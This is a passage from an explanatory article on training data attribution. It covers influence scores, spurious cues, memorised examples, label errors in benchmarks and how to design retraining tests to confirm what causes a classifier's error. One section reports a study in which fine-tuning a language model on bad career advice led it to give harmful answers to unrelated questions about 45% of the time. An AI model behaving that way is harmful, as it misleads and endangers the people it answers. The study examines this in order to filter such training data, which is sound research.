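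They attribute part of the problem to a "cancellation effect". If half the training examples push a parameter up and half push it down, the parameter hardly moves, but every example still has a large gradient for it and so gets a large score. In a small news classifier, the biases (constants added to a layer's outputs) moved a total of 0.74 during training, compared with 4.37 for the other parameters measured, but the total size of their gradients was slightly larger, at 627,206 against 559,142. Later layers also had more cancellation than early ones.

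Their word-embedding score adds up a product of gradients for each word that the two texts share:

Σ ∇L(z, w) · ∇L(t, w)

where ∇L(z, w) is the gradient of the loss on training example z for the embedding of word w, and ∇L(t, w) is the same for the test input. The score does more than count shared words, because each gradient also passes through the later layers and so depends on context. For two sentences that use "not" to express dislike, the product for "not" was 0.34. When one of the sentences used it in the phrase "not only", the product was −0.05.

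To test the scores, Yeh and colleagues removed between 10 and 100 of the most helpful or most harmful training comments for each of 40 test comments, and retrained the model ten times for each number removed. The table gives the average change in the model's output for the recorded label.

| Model | Score | Helpful comments removed | Harmful comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Influence function, last layer | −0.008 | 0.014 |
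| | TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | 0.023 |
| | TracIn, word embeddings | −0.100 | 0.149 |
| RoBERTa | Influence function, last layer | −0.011 | 0.023 |
| | TracIn, last layer | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| | TracIn, word embeddings | −0.030 | 0.033 |

The advantage of word embeddings is far too large to be due to chance with BERT, but the evidence is much weaker with RoBERTa, a larger related model, because the standard deviations are around 0.02.

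They also tried to correct 40 misclassified comments. For each one, they removed the 50 most harmful training comments and retrained. This corrected the error 73% of the time with a word-embedding score and 33% with last-layer influence functions. Retraining without removing anything corrected it 30% of the time, so using the last-layer list was barely better than retraining alone. The researchers chose cases with a predicted probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so these were not confident errors, and a small change could reverse them.

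Later work disputes the advice to use the first layer. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa and three newer language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on eight language tasks with artificial noise in the training data. They removed the 30% of examples that each version of the scores rated worst, retrained, and repeated each comparison with ten random seeds. The middle attention layers, which combine information from different words, gave the best results. The amount of cancellation did not reliably indicate which layers to use.

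The two papers may both be right, because Vitel and Chhabra measured overall accuracy after a large clean-up, while Yeh and colleagues measured the effect on particular test comments. Recent work often evaluates scores by how well they find planted label errors, as *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) does in five text datasets with 20% of the labels flipped. As with images, finding planted errors doesn't show that a method can explain a particular test error.

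### Correct labels and misleading cues

A spurious cue is a feature that is correlated with a label in the training data but not in the task the model is supposed to learn. Suppose that 100 correctly labelled film reviews in the training data contain the word "Tuesday", and that 90 of them are positive and 10 negative. A logistic regression whose only feature is this word will give any new review containing it a 90% probability of being positive. If the new review is negative, the model makes a confident error, even though none of the 90 positive reviews that led to it is mislabelled or even unusual.

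Removing one of the 90 positive reviews lowers the probability of "positive" only to 89.9%, and the developer would have to remove 80 of them to bring it down to 50%. Self-influence would rank the ten negative reviews first because they are the minority, like the five correctly labelled sheep in the barn where the other 45 were mislabelled. But these ten reviews are the only evidence against the cue, so deleting them would push the probability towards 100%.

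*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) looks for a cue of this kind in natural language inference, the task of predicting whether one sentence implies another. Sentence pairs that share many words often have the label "entailment", so a model can do well by checking for shared words alone.

They fine-tuned the last four layers and output layer of BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs, and trained a similar model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. To check the influence scores, they removed a tenth of the training data at a time, retrained with five random seeds, and measured how much the model's confidence in its original prediction changed. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

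| Training examples removed | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest support for the prediction | −6.00 | −11.62 |
| Strongest opposition to the prediction | +0.17 | +2.01 |
| Scores closest to zero | −1.30 | +1.01 |
| Random | −1.67 | +0.13 |

The scores clearly identified, as a group, the training examples that supported a prediction. When the prediction is wrong, these are the harmful examples, because both tasks have only two classes. But removing 1,000 supporting examples lowered confidence by only 6 to 12 points on average, which would not reverse most confident errors.

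In one case, the inference model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". The strongest supporting examples included a pair in which both sentences were "Because you're having fun." Another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". None of the supporting examples involves managers or the passive voice, but in all of them the two sentences share words. The sentences in the strongest opposing examples, which are labelled "non-entailment", also share words. Han and colleagues suspect that the model was relying on this overlap.

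Han and colleagues then measured how much more overlap there was among training pairs with extreme scores, whether supporting or opposing. The effect was about five times as strong for test pairs designed to have complete overlap as for ordinary pairs. It was also almost identical whether the model answered "entailment", as the cue suggests, or "non-entailment". The pattern alone therefore can't show that the cue caused a given answer, because it might appear simply when training pairs with high overlap resemble the test pairs. They describe a cue's presence in the top-ranked examples as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it.

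*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) highlights the words that contribute most to each training example's score, which makes cues easier to see. Some film reviews contain a numerical rating, such as 8/10. When the researchers changed the ratings in test reviews to the opposite extreme, 38% of the predictions changed, so the model was using them. RelatIF scores with highlighting put a rating among the five most prominent words for 98% of the test reviews, compared with none without highlighting.

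They also examined a real error in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. The model got "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?" wrong, and the training question with the highest RelatIF score was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" The two questions have nearly the same wording but unrelated topics.

To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers rephrased every test question of this form. Asking whether X and Y are the same shouldn't change the answer, but it changed 10% of the predictions. Asking whether X is different from Y should reverse every answer, but it reversed only 23% of the predictions. The model was evidently not handling the wording properly. However, questions of this form didn't favour either answer in the training data, so the wording is not a spurious cue in the strict sense. The test also doesn't show that the basil question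 caused the error, because the researchers changed the test questions and not the training data.

A small user study suggests that it is hard to find a cue by reading training examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted cues in film reviews, for example by adding one of six neutral adjectives to the positive training reviews. Nine graduate students looked at misclassified test reviews and tried to identify the cue. They were right 3.7% of the time when they saw the most influential training reviews, 31.6% when they saw highlighted words in the test review, and 47.0% when they saw highlighted words in the influential training reviews.

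For each of their 40 misclassified comments, Yeh and colleagues blanked out only the most harmful word in each of the 200 most harmful training comments, then retrained the model. This corrected the error 70% of the time with the word-embedding score and 30% of the time with last-layer influence functions, which was the same rate as plain retraining. The labels did not change, so these errors depended on particular words in the training comments.

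If the training examples that cause an error are correctly labelled, adding data may work better than deleting it. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) searches for training posts that closely resemble a misclassified post and carry the wrongly predicted label. It proposes correcting the labels of those that are mislabelled and creating additional examples based on those that do belong to the opposite class. Because the search relies on similarity, the posts it finds are only possible causes of the error.

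### Memorised sentences

Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorise atypical photographs and benefit from doing so, and the same seems to hold for text. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) ranked training examples by self-influence, their estimate of memorisation. Their main dataset had 6,920 sentences from film reviews, with individual phrases also labelled positive or negative. The table gives the average share of positive phrases in each group of sentences.

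| Sentences | Labelled negative | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Most memorised tenth | 35.8% | 74.0% |
| All | 23.2% | 86.4% |
| Least memorised tenth | 14.9% | 94.5% |

The most memorised sentences tend to mix praise and criticism. One labelled negative says that a film begins with "tremendous promise" before it sinks under clichés. Zheng and Jiang divided each sentence's memorisation score among its words and found that the model had to memorise mainly the words that pointed away from the label, such as "tremendous promise". Someone skimming the list could easily mistake such sentences for labelling errors.

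Removing the most memorised 30% of the film-review sentences lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. Removing memorised examples also did more harm than random removal in an inference task and in sorting questions by topic. The difference for film reviews is small, but if most of the memorised sentences were mislabelled, a developer would expect removing them to do less harm than random removal.

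Bejan and colleagues found that their self-influence rankings of text were fairly stable between runs. They also tested whether removing high-scoring examples improves a classifier, using 144,000 Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels that they expected to be noisy. Accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.15% when they removed the top 5%, and to 92.86% when they removed the top 10%. These are the best results from three versions of the score, so the real benefit may be even smaller.

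They had more success when they kept all the comments and let an algorithm decide during training how often to use each part of the ranking. With a different model, this raised accuracy from 91.73% to 93.61%, compared with 91.80% for removing the top 5%. The algorithm used the highest-scoring comments heavily throughout training, so many of them must have been useful despite the problems with some of their labels.

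Removal worked much better on web-crawled translations, where more than 90% of the data was noise. Training on only the 10% with the lowest self-influence raised a standard measure of translation quality from 21.4 to 30.5.

### Bad advice and its effects

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) distinguish how wrong a training example is from how much it affects a language model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Such training can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and this model did so about 45% of the time. The researchers then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways, and trained 12 models for each way of choosing.

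| Examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest influence on harmful answers | about 40% |
| Lowest influence on harmful answers | almost 55% |
| Rated most harmful by a safety classifier | no significant change |
| Rated least harmful by a safety classifier | about 47% |

The researchers also had a language model rate each example for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence. These ratings correlated only moderately with influence, and choosing training examples by rating changed the model's behaviour less than choosing them by influence. When half the training examples were good advice, the safety classifier separated good from bad better than the influence scores did, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917, but filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with the classifier.

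This is good causal evidence for groups of over a thousand examples, but it concerns a model's general behaviour, not a single misclassified input. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also used retraining in *Under the Influence*, with small language models they trained from scratch. The most influential texts were relevant on average but didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact under study.

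Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples differ between models. For career and education advice, the influence rankings from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while those from two runs of the same model agreed at 0.75 to 0.85. A piece of advice is equally wrong whichever model learns from it, so no measure of wrongness could match both models' rankings.

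## How can a real cause be told from an artefact?

A developer can check in several ways whether a list of suspicious training examples explains a confident error. The table lists the checks from least to most effort. The first three need only the trained model, and any of them may show that retraining isn't worthwhile.

| Check | Extra training runs | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
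| Look at the test label | None | The model was right after all | Why the model gave its answer, if the label is correct |
| Look for the same examples in lists for unrelated inputs | None | The examples affect the model in general | Whether they also cause this error |
| Compare raw and normalised rankings | None | Whether a score comes from a large gradient or a close match | What would happen without the example |
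| Train again on the same data | 5 to 20 | Whether the error and the list recur | What causes an error that recurs |
| Remove the named examples | About 20, plus 20 for controls | Whether the error depends on them as a group | Whether their labels are the problem |
| Relabel the named examples | About 20 | Whether correct labels would fix the error | Whether the wrong labels alone produced it |

### Is the test label right?

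The model's answer for the hillside photograph counts as an error only because the photograph is labelled "sheep". If the photograph really shows a dog, the model is right. The training examples that are harmful to "sheep" then include the ones it learned the correct answer from, and deleting them would damage the model.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm picked out examples for which a model confidently predicted another class. Five crowdworkers then checked each of these examples, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The share of wrong labels averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of sketches. These are minimum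 figures because the workers saw only examples the algorithm had picked.

Those examples are much like confident errors. In CIFAR-10, 54 of 275 (20%) had wrong labels, compared with 2,916 of 5,440 (54%) in ImageNet. This kind of disagreement between model and label is therefore much stronger evidence against the label in ImageNet than in CIFAR-10.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators label ImageNet's 50,000 validation images from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, twice the earlier minimum. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

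In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new labels to measure how often a classifier's apparent error is really an error in the test set.

| ImageNet validation images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All | 11.1% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 28% |
| Those whose recorded label gets the lowest average probability from 66 classifiers (3.8% of all images) | 58% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong (also 3.8%) | 61% |

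A developer can run the test input through a few other classifiers. If none of them predicts the recorded label, a wrong label becomes the leading explanation. This doesn't prove the label is wrong, because the other classifiers may have learned the same mistake from the same training data. When all 66 classifiers predicted something other than an image's recorded label, the label was still correct 39% of the time.

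Someone has to look at the image to tell a real cause from an artefact, and even then the answer may be unclear. Two complete relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. One image labelled as a Saharan horned viper actually shows a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

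### Comparing lists

If the test label is right, the next step is to compute lists for a few hundred other test inputs. Suppose the newborn lamb appears in the top ten for 150 of 200 unrelated photographs, while the sheep labelled "dog" appears for only four, all of them photographs of sheep. The lamb clearly affects the model in general. That makes it a less interesting candidate cause of this error but doesn't rule it out, because an example that affects many predictions may affect this one too, as the outliers in Barshan and colleagues' retraining test did.

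The comparison should also include some related inputs. If the model mistakes other sheep for dogs too, and the same mislabelled image tops their lists, the pattern is consistent with a shared cause.

Comparing the raw and normalised rankings also helps to identify real causes. An image near the top of both, like the mislabelled hillside sheep, is the most likely to be a real cause. An image that ranks high only in the raw list, like the lamb, may be there just because the model fits it badly. One that ranks high only in the normalised list, like the white dog, may matter only as part of a group.

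Two rankings of training examples can differ even when both are accurate. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a logistic regression on pictures of clothes, a model simple enough to calculate each example's effect exactly. The exact rankings still changed when they measured the model's output for a class instead of the loss, or when they removed examples instead of giving them more weight. A developer therefore needs to decide what to measure before comparing methods.

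For a wrong prediction, the margin is usually the most useful quantity. It is the model's output for the true class minus its highest output for any other class, and the prediction becomes correct when it rises above zero. The loss can be misleading because it can fall when the margin does not improve. Suppose a model mistakes a sheep for a dog, and removing a training image changes the probabilities of dog, sheep and cat from 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30 to 0.49, 0.27 and 0.24. The loss on "sheep" falls from 1.39 to 1.31, but the margin also falls slightly, so the model is no closer to predicting "sheep".

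The last check before changing any data is to train the model several more times on the same data. Scores can vary a good deal between runs, so an appearance in only one run's list is weak evidence that an image caused the error. The repeated runs also show whether the error itself recurs, which matters even more. If the model misclassifies the hillside sheep in only one run out of 20, a single retraining will appear to correct the error 95% of the time, whatever the developer removed.

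### Designing a retraining test

A removal test compares networks trained with and without the suspected examples. A relabelling test keeps the examples but corrects their labels. Either test can cover one example or a group, but it is usually better to start with a group, because changing one example may have little effect if near copies of it are left unchanged.

The new networks in such a test should be trained from scratch, because continuing to train the existing network can itself change the test loss, as Epifano and colleagues found. Each condition also needs more than one run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the effect of a removal on a single run as potentially "noisy and idiosyncratic", and instead defines the effect as an average over possible runs.

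Pairing the runs removes some of the noise. In a test on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) gave both runs of each pair the same starting parameters and the same batches in the same order, except that one run had an example removed. That example's batch had seven examples instead of eight, and every later batch stayed the same.

It also helps to choose the examples before retraining. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) measured how removing, relabelling and upweighting training examples affected a model's errors, and kept the examples whose effects were statistically significant at the 5% level. That was good enough for its mock-up interface. But about one in 20 examples with no effect will pass this threshold by chance, so a developer who screened all 10,000 animal photographs this way could end up with about 500 false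 suspects.

Every removal test needs a control, because removing any training data changes the model a little. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) found that in image generators, removing random training images lowered the similarity between an image and its regenerated version by 2% to 3%. It also notes that a method can reliably beat random removal and still have only a small effect.

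Random images would be too weak a control for the hillside sheep. Removing any ten images labelled "dog" makes the model slightly less likely to predict "dog", and removing badly fitted images changes the parameters more than removing well-fitted ones. The controls should therefore match the named images in label and training loss. The loss should be averaged over the whole of training, because a network that has memorised a wrong label has almost no loss on it by the end. The controls should also exclude other sheep labelled "dog", since they may be part of the same cause.

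Relabelling needs its own control, because ten new "sheep" labels add evidence for that class, which might correct the error even if the old labels had not caused it. One option is to correct the labels of ten other mislabelled sheep photographs that look nothing like the test photograph.

### Twenty runs of each kind

Suppose the developer identifies the ten highest-scoring images, all sheep labelled "dog", and picks ten matched controls. The developer then trains 20 networks under each of four conditions and counts how many classify the hillside sheep as a dog.

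| Training data | Runs with the error |
|---|---|
| Everything | 18 of 20 |
| Without the named ten | 5 of 20 |
| Without the ten controls | 17 of 20 |
| With the named ten relabelled "sheep" | 3 of 20 |

If removal made no difference, a gap as large as 18 errors against 5 would arise by chance about once in 15,000 experiments. The gap between removing the named images and removing the controls, 5 errors against 17, would arise about once in 3,000. The ten images together are therefore a major cause of the error, at least for this kind of network and this dataset, and the effect is specific to them. Removing them lowered the error rate by 65 percentage points, but with 20 runs per condition, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 80 points.

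The difference between removal and relabelling (5 versus 3) could easily be chance. But the images stop causing the error once their labels are corrected, which suggests that the problem is in the labels rather than the images.

Removing all ten images together does not show that each one matters. One near-duplicate might account for the whole effect, or any six of the ten might be enough. To find out, the developer could remove five at a time. If the error still occurs in about 18 runs whichever half is missing, either half is enough to produce it. The five errors that remain without the ten images must have another source, such as similar images further down the list.

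Other results would lead to different conclusions.

| Everything | Named ten removed | Controls removed | Named ten relabelled | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17 | 17 | 17 | The ten are not a main cause, or enough similar images remain to produce the error without them |
| 18 | 6 | 7 | 5 | Removing almost any ten badly fitted "dog" images corrects the error, so the named ones are not special |
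| 18 | 16 | 17 | 4 | The training set has too few correctly labelled sheep like this one, and relabelling supplies them |
| 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 | The error depends heavily on chance, and 20 runs are too few to separate the conditions |

We would expect the first row if forty similar sheep images had gone into the "dog" folder and the developer removed only ten. The developer would then need to search for the rest and remove or relabel them all. In the last row, a gap like that between 9 and 4 would arise by chance about one time in six.

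Eighty training runs are infeasible for a large language model but practical for a small classifier. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of CIFAR-10 in 17 seconds. At that speed, 80 runs on the full dataset would take about 45 minutes.

### Less confident but still wrong

Counting wrong answers can hide a real effect, especially when the model is confident. In the two-class version of the hillside error, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.97 and "sheep" 0.03. The odds are about 32 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 32 is about 3.5, so the margin is −3.5. If removing a group of images raises the margin by 2, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.81 and the loss on "sheep" drops from 3.5 to 1.7, but the answer is still "dog".

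The same shift of 2 would have corrected any error with a probability below 0.88. Whether an answer changes depends on the model's initial confidence as well as on how much the removed images mattered, so the developer should record the margin in every run. If removing the named images raises the margin by 2 on average and removing the controls raises it by 0.1, the named images contribute to the error even if no answer changes. When an error is marginal, the developer may instead blame images that had little to do with it, because a shift of 0.2 can correct the error and almost any change to the data might produce a shift of that size.

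### The smallest set that changes the answer

A developer can ask how few training examples would have to be removed to change the prediction, instead of starting from a list. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) studied this question for logistic regression on five binary text classification tasks. They used an influence function to estimate how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability, then added up the estimates, starting with the largest, until the total was enough to change the predicted class. A refined version updates the parameters as if those examples were gone, recalculates the estimates and looks for a smaller set within the first. They checked each set by retraining without it.

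| Task | Test inputs with a set | Answer changed after retraining | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| Essay grades | 12% | 11% | 134 |
| Emotions | 91% | 91% | 345 |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 177 |

The figures are for the refined version with word counts as features. When the method found a set, it usually contained 1% to 4% of the training data, and removing it nearly always worked. The set's size was related to the model's confidence, but some confident predictions depended on only a few examples.

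The model classified a film review as negative although it praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". Removing a single training review, which called another film a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", reversed the prediction. The training review is correctly labelled as negative, and the two reviews just share some unusual words.

Most of the test inputs in the table were classified correctly, and the method found such sets for them too, so the existence of a set is not evidence of a fault. Different sets may also change the same answer, and with random training the set may depend on the seed. The size of the set is more informative. If most predictions take about 150 removals to reverse and this one takes a single removal, the removed example deserves a close look.

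Yang, Xu and Yu (*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, 2023) asked how few training examples would have to be relabelled, rather than removed, to change a prediction. On unaltered training data, the relabelling sets were much smaller than the removal sets, averaging 67 examples against 440 for loan applications, 139 against 637 for film reviews and 49 against 412 for hate speech. However, the relabelling sets were less reliable. Relabelling one and retraining changed the prediction between 51% and 87% of the time.

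The formula for logistic regression explains the difference in size. The training gradient is −r · y · x, where r is the residual, y the recorded label and x the input. Removing the example takes this gradient away. Relabelling it also adds the gradient for the opposite label, (1 − r) · y · x, so the total change is

(1 − r) · y · x + r · y · x = y · x

The residual cancels out of the estimated effect of relabelling, so relabelling a well-fitted example with a residual of 0.02 has 50 times the estimated effect of removing it. For a mislabelled example with a residual of 0.95, the two effects are almost the same.

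A search for the best labels to change can therefore rank correct labels above wrong ones, which is a problem when the aim is to find label errors. The white dog, with a similarity of 0.9, would rank above the mislabelled hillside sheep, with a similarity of 0.8. Relabelling the dog as "sheep" would push the prediction towards the right answer, but the new label would be false.

Experiments with planted errors are consistent with this. Yang, Xu and Yu changed 30% of the training labels and looked for sets of training examples that would correct the resulting misclassifications. The table shows the average number of planted errors in these sets divided by the sets' average size.

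| Method | Loan applications | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (refined version) | 63% | 46% | 83% |
| Relabelling | 34% | 38% | 87% |

For loans and film reviews, the share of planted errors in the relabelling sets was barely above the 30% in the data as a whole. The paper recommends relabelling because it gives a reviewer fewer examples to check. It does, but on two of the three datasets a larger share of those examples had correct labels. A developer should therefore correct only the wrong labels in the set, then check whether the prediction still changes.

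### Datamodels

These methods rely on influence functions in simple models. Ilyas and colleagues took a more direct approach that also works for deep networks. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded each network's margin on every test image. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin from which training images were present:

margin ≈ w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

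Here sᵢ is 1 if training image i was in the half and 0 if it wasn't, and wᵢ is the estimated effect of including the image. This formula is called a datamodel. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero. The sum of a group's weights predicts the effect of removing that group.

This simple formula ignores any interaction between training images, so it could easily have failed. To test it, the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, retrained, and compared the actual changes in margin with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. Influence functions usually predict such changes far less accurately in deep networks, but this method took hundreds of thousands of training runs.

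They then used the datamodels to find small sets of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a test image on average. Removing 250 or fewer training images was enough for about half of 300 randomly chosen test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. Retraining confirmed more than 90% of the sets. The best of the other scoring methods needed over 600 removals to reach the same fifth of the test images. Mislabelling training images was even more effective than removing them, and 35 chosen images were enough for half of the test set.

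These results mostly concern correct predictions that become wrong, so they don't show how many removals it takes to correct a confident error. They also describe the average behaviour of many networks. But they suggest that a typical prediction depends on dozens or hundreds of training images, and that a list of five or ten images will often contain only a small part of the cause.

Training examples for language models can be changed in even more ways, because they are often pieces of writing with no single label to correct. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting influential examples, giving them more weight and rewriting them. It also cites evidence that influence estimates may correspond only weakly to the actual effects of these changes.

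### Testing a cause on many errors

A single error gives one result per training run, but if the same training examples cause many errors, each run provides more evidence. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues look for such errors in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) by grouping test inputs that the training data influence in similar ways.

A full description of those influences would need one number per training example. The method compresses it to about 100 numbers, chosen so that the dot product of a training example's numbers and a test input's numbers approximates the influence score. A standard clustering algorithm then groups test inputs with similar numbers. In the last layer, two errors are similar when their residuals and features are similar, so sheep mistaken for dogs will tend to form one group and trucks mistaken for cars another. For each group, the method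 lists the training examples with the most harmful total influence.

Among 5,000 ImageNet test images, the method found 25 groups in which the network was right at most 40% of the time. One group was mainly sidewinders that the network often classified as horned vipers, and its most harmful training images were horned vipers. Volkov and colleagues found the same two snakes confused in the validation labels, so some of these errors may come from wrong labels in the test or training data. Another group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks, and its most harmful training images all contained a clock hand, which looks a little like a thin snake.

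The method also picked up doubtful test labels. A BERT model made 475 errors on 7,600 news articles, and nine groups contained over 90% of them. The larger of the two groups that Wang and colleagues describe had 139 articles, nearly all labelled "science/technology", that the model classified as "business". One reports higher profits and sales at the chip maker Intel. Wang and colleagues suggest that these articles may be mislabelled, though many would fit both categories. Someone who looked only at the training data for the causes of these errors would be trying to explain many answers that were arguably right.

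Wang and colleagues treat the most harmful training examples as the root cause of a group's errors, but in these two cases they didn't retrain the model without those examples. Similar influence scores also don't prove a shared cause, because any two sheep that the model mistakes for dogs will have similar residuals.

To test a suspected cause, a developer could take 40 photographs of sheep that the model mistakes for dogs, use 20 to choose the suspicious training images, and hold out the other 20. Training the model 20 times with those images removed or relabelled would give 400 results on the held-out photographs. The 20 results from each run are not independent because they come from the same network, so holding out photographs doesn't replace repeated runs or matched controls. If the change corrects most of the first 20 errors but few of the held-out ones, the chosen training images probably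 affect mainly the photographs used to choose them, and the held-out errors need another explanation.
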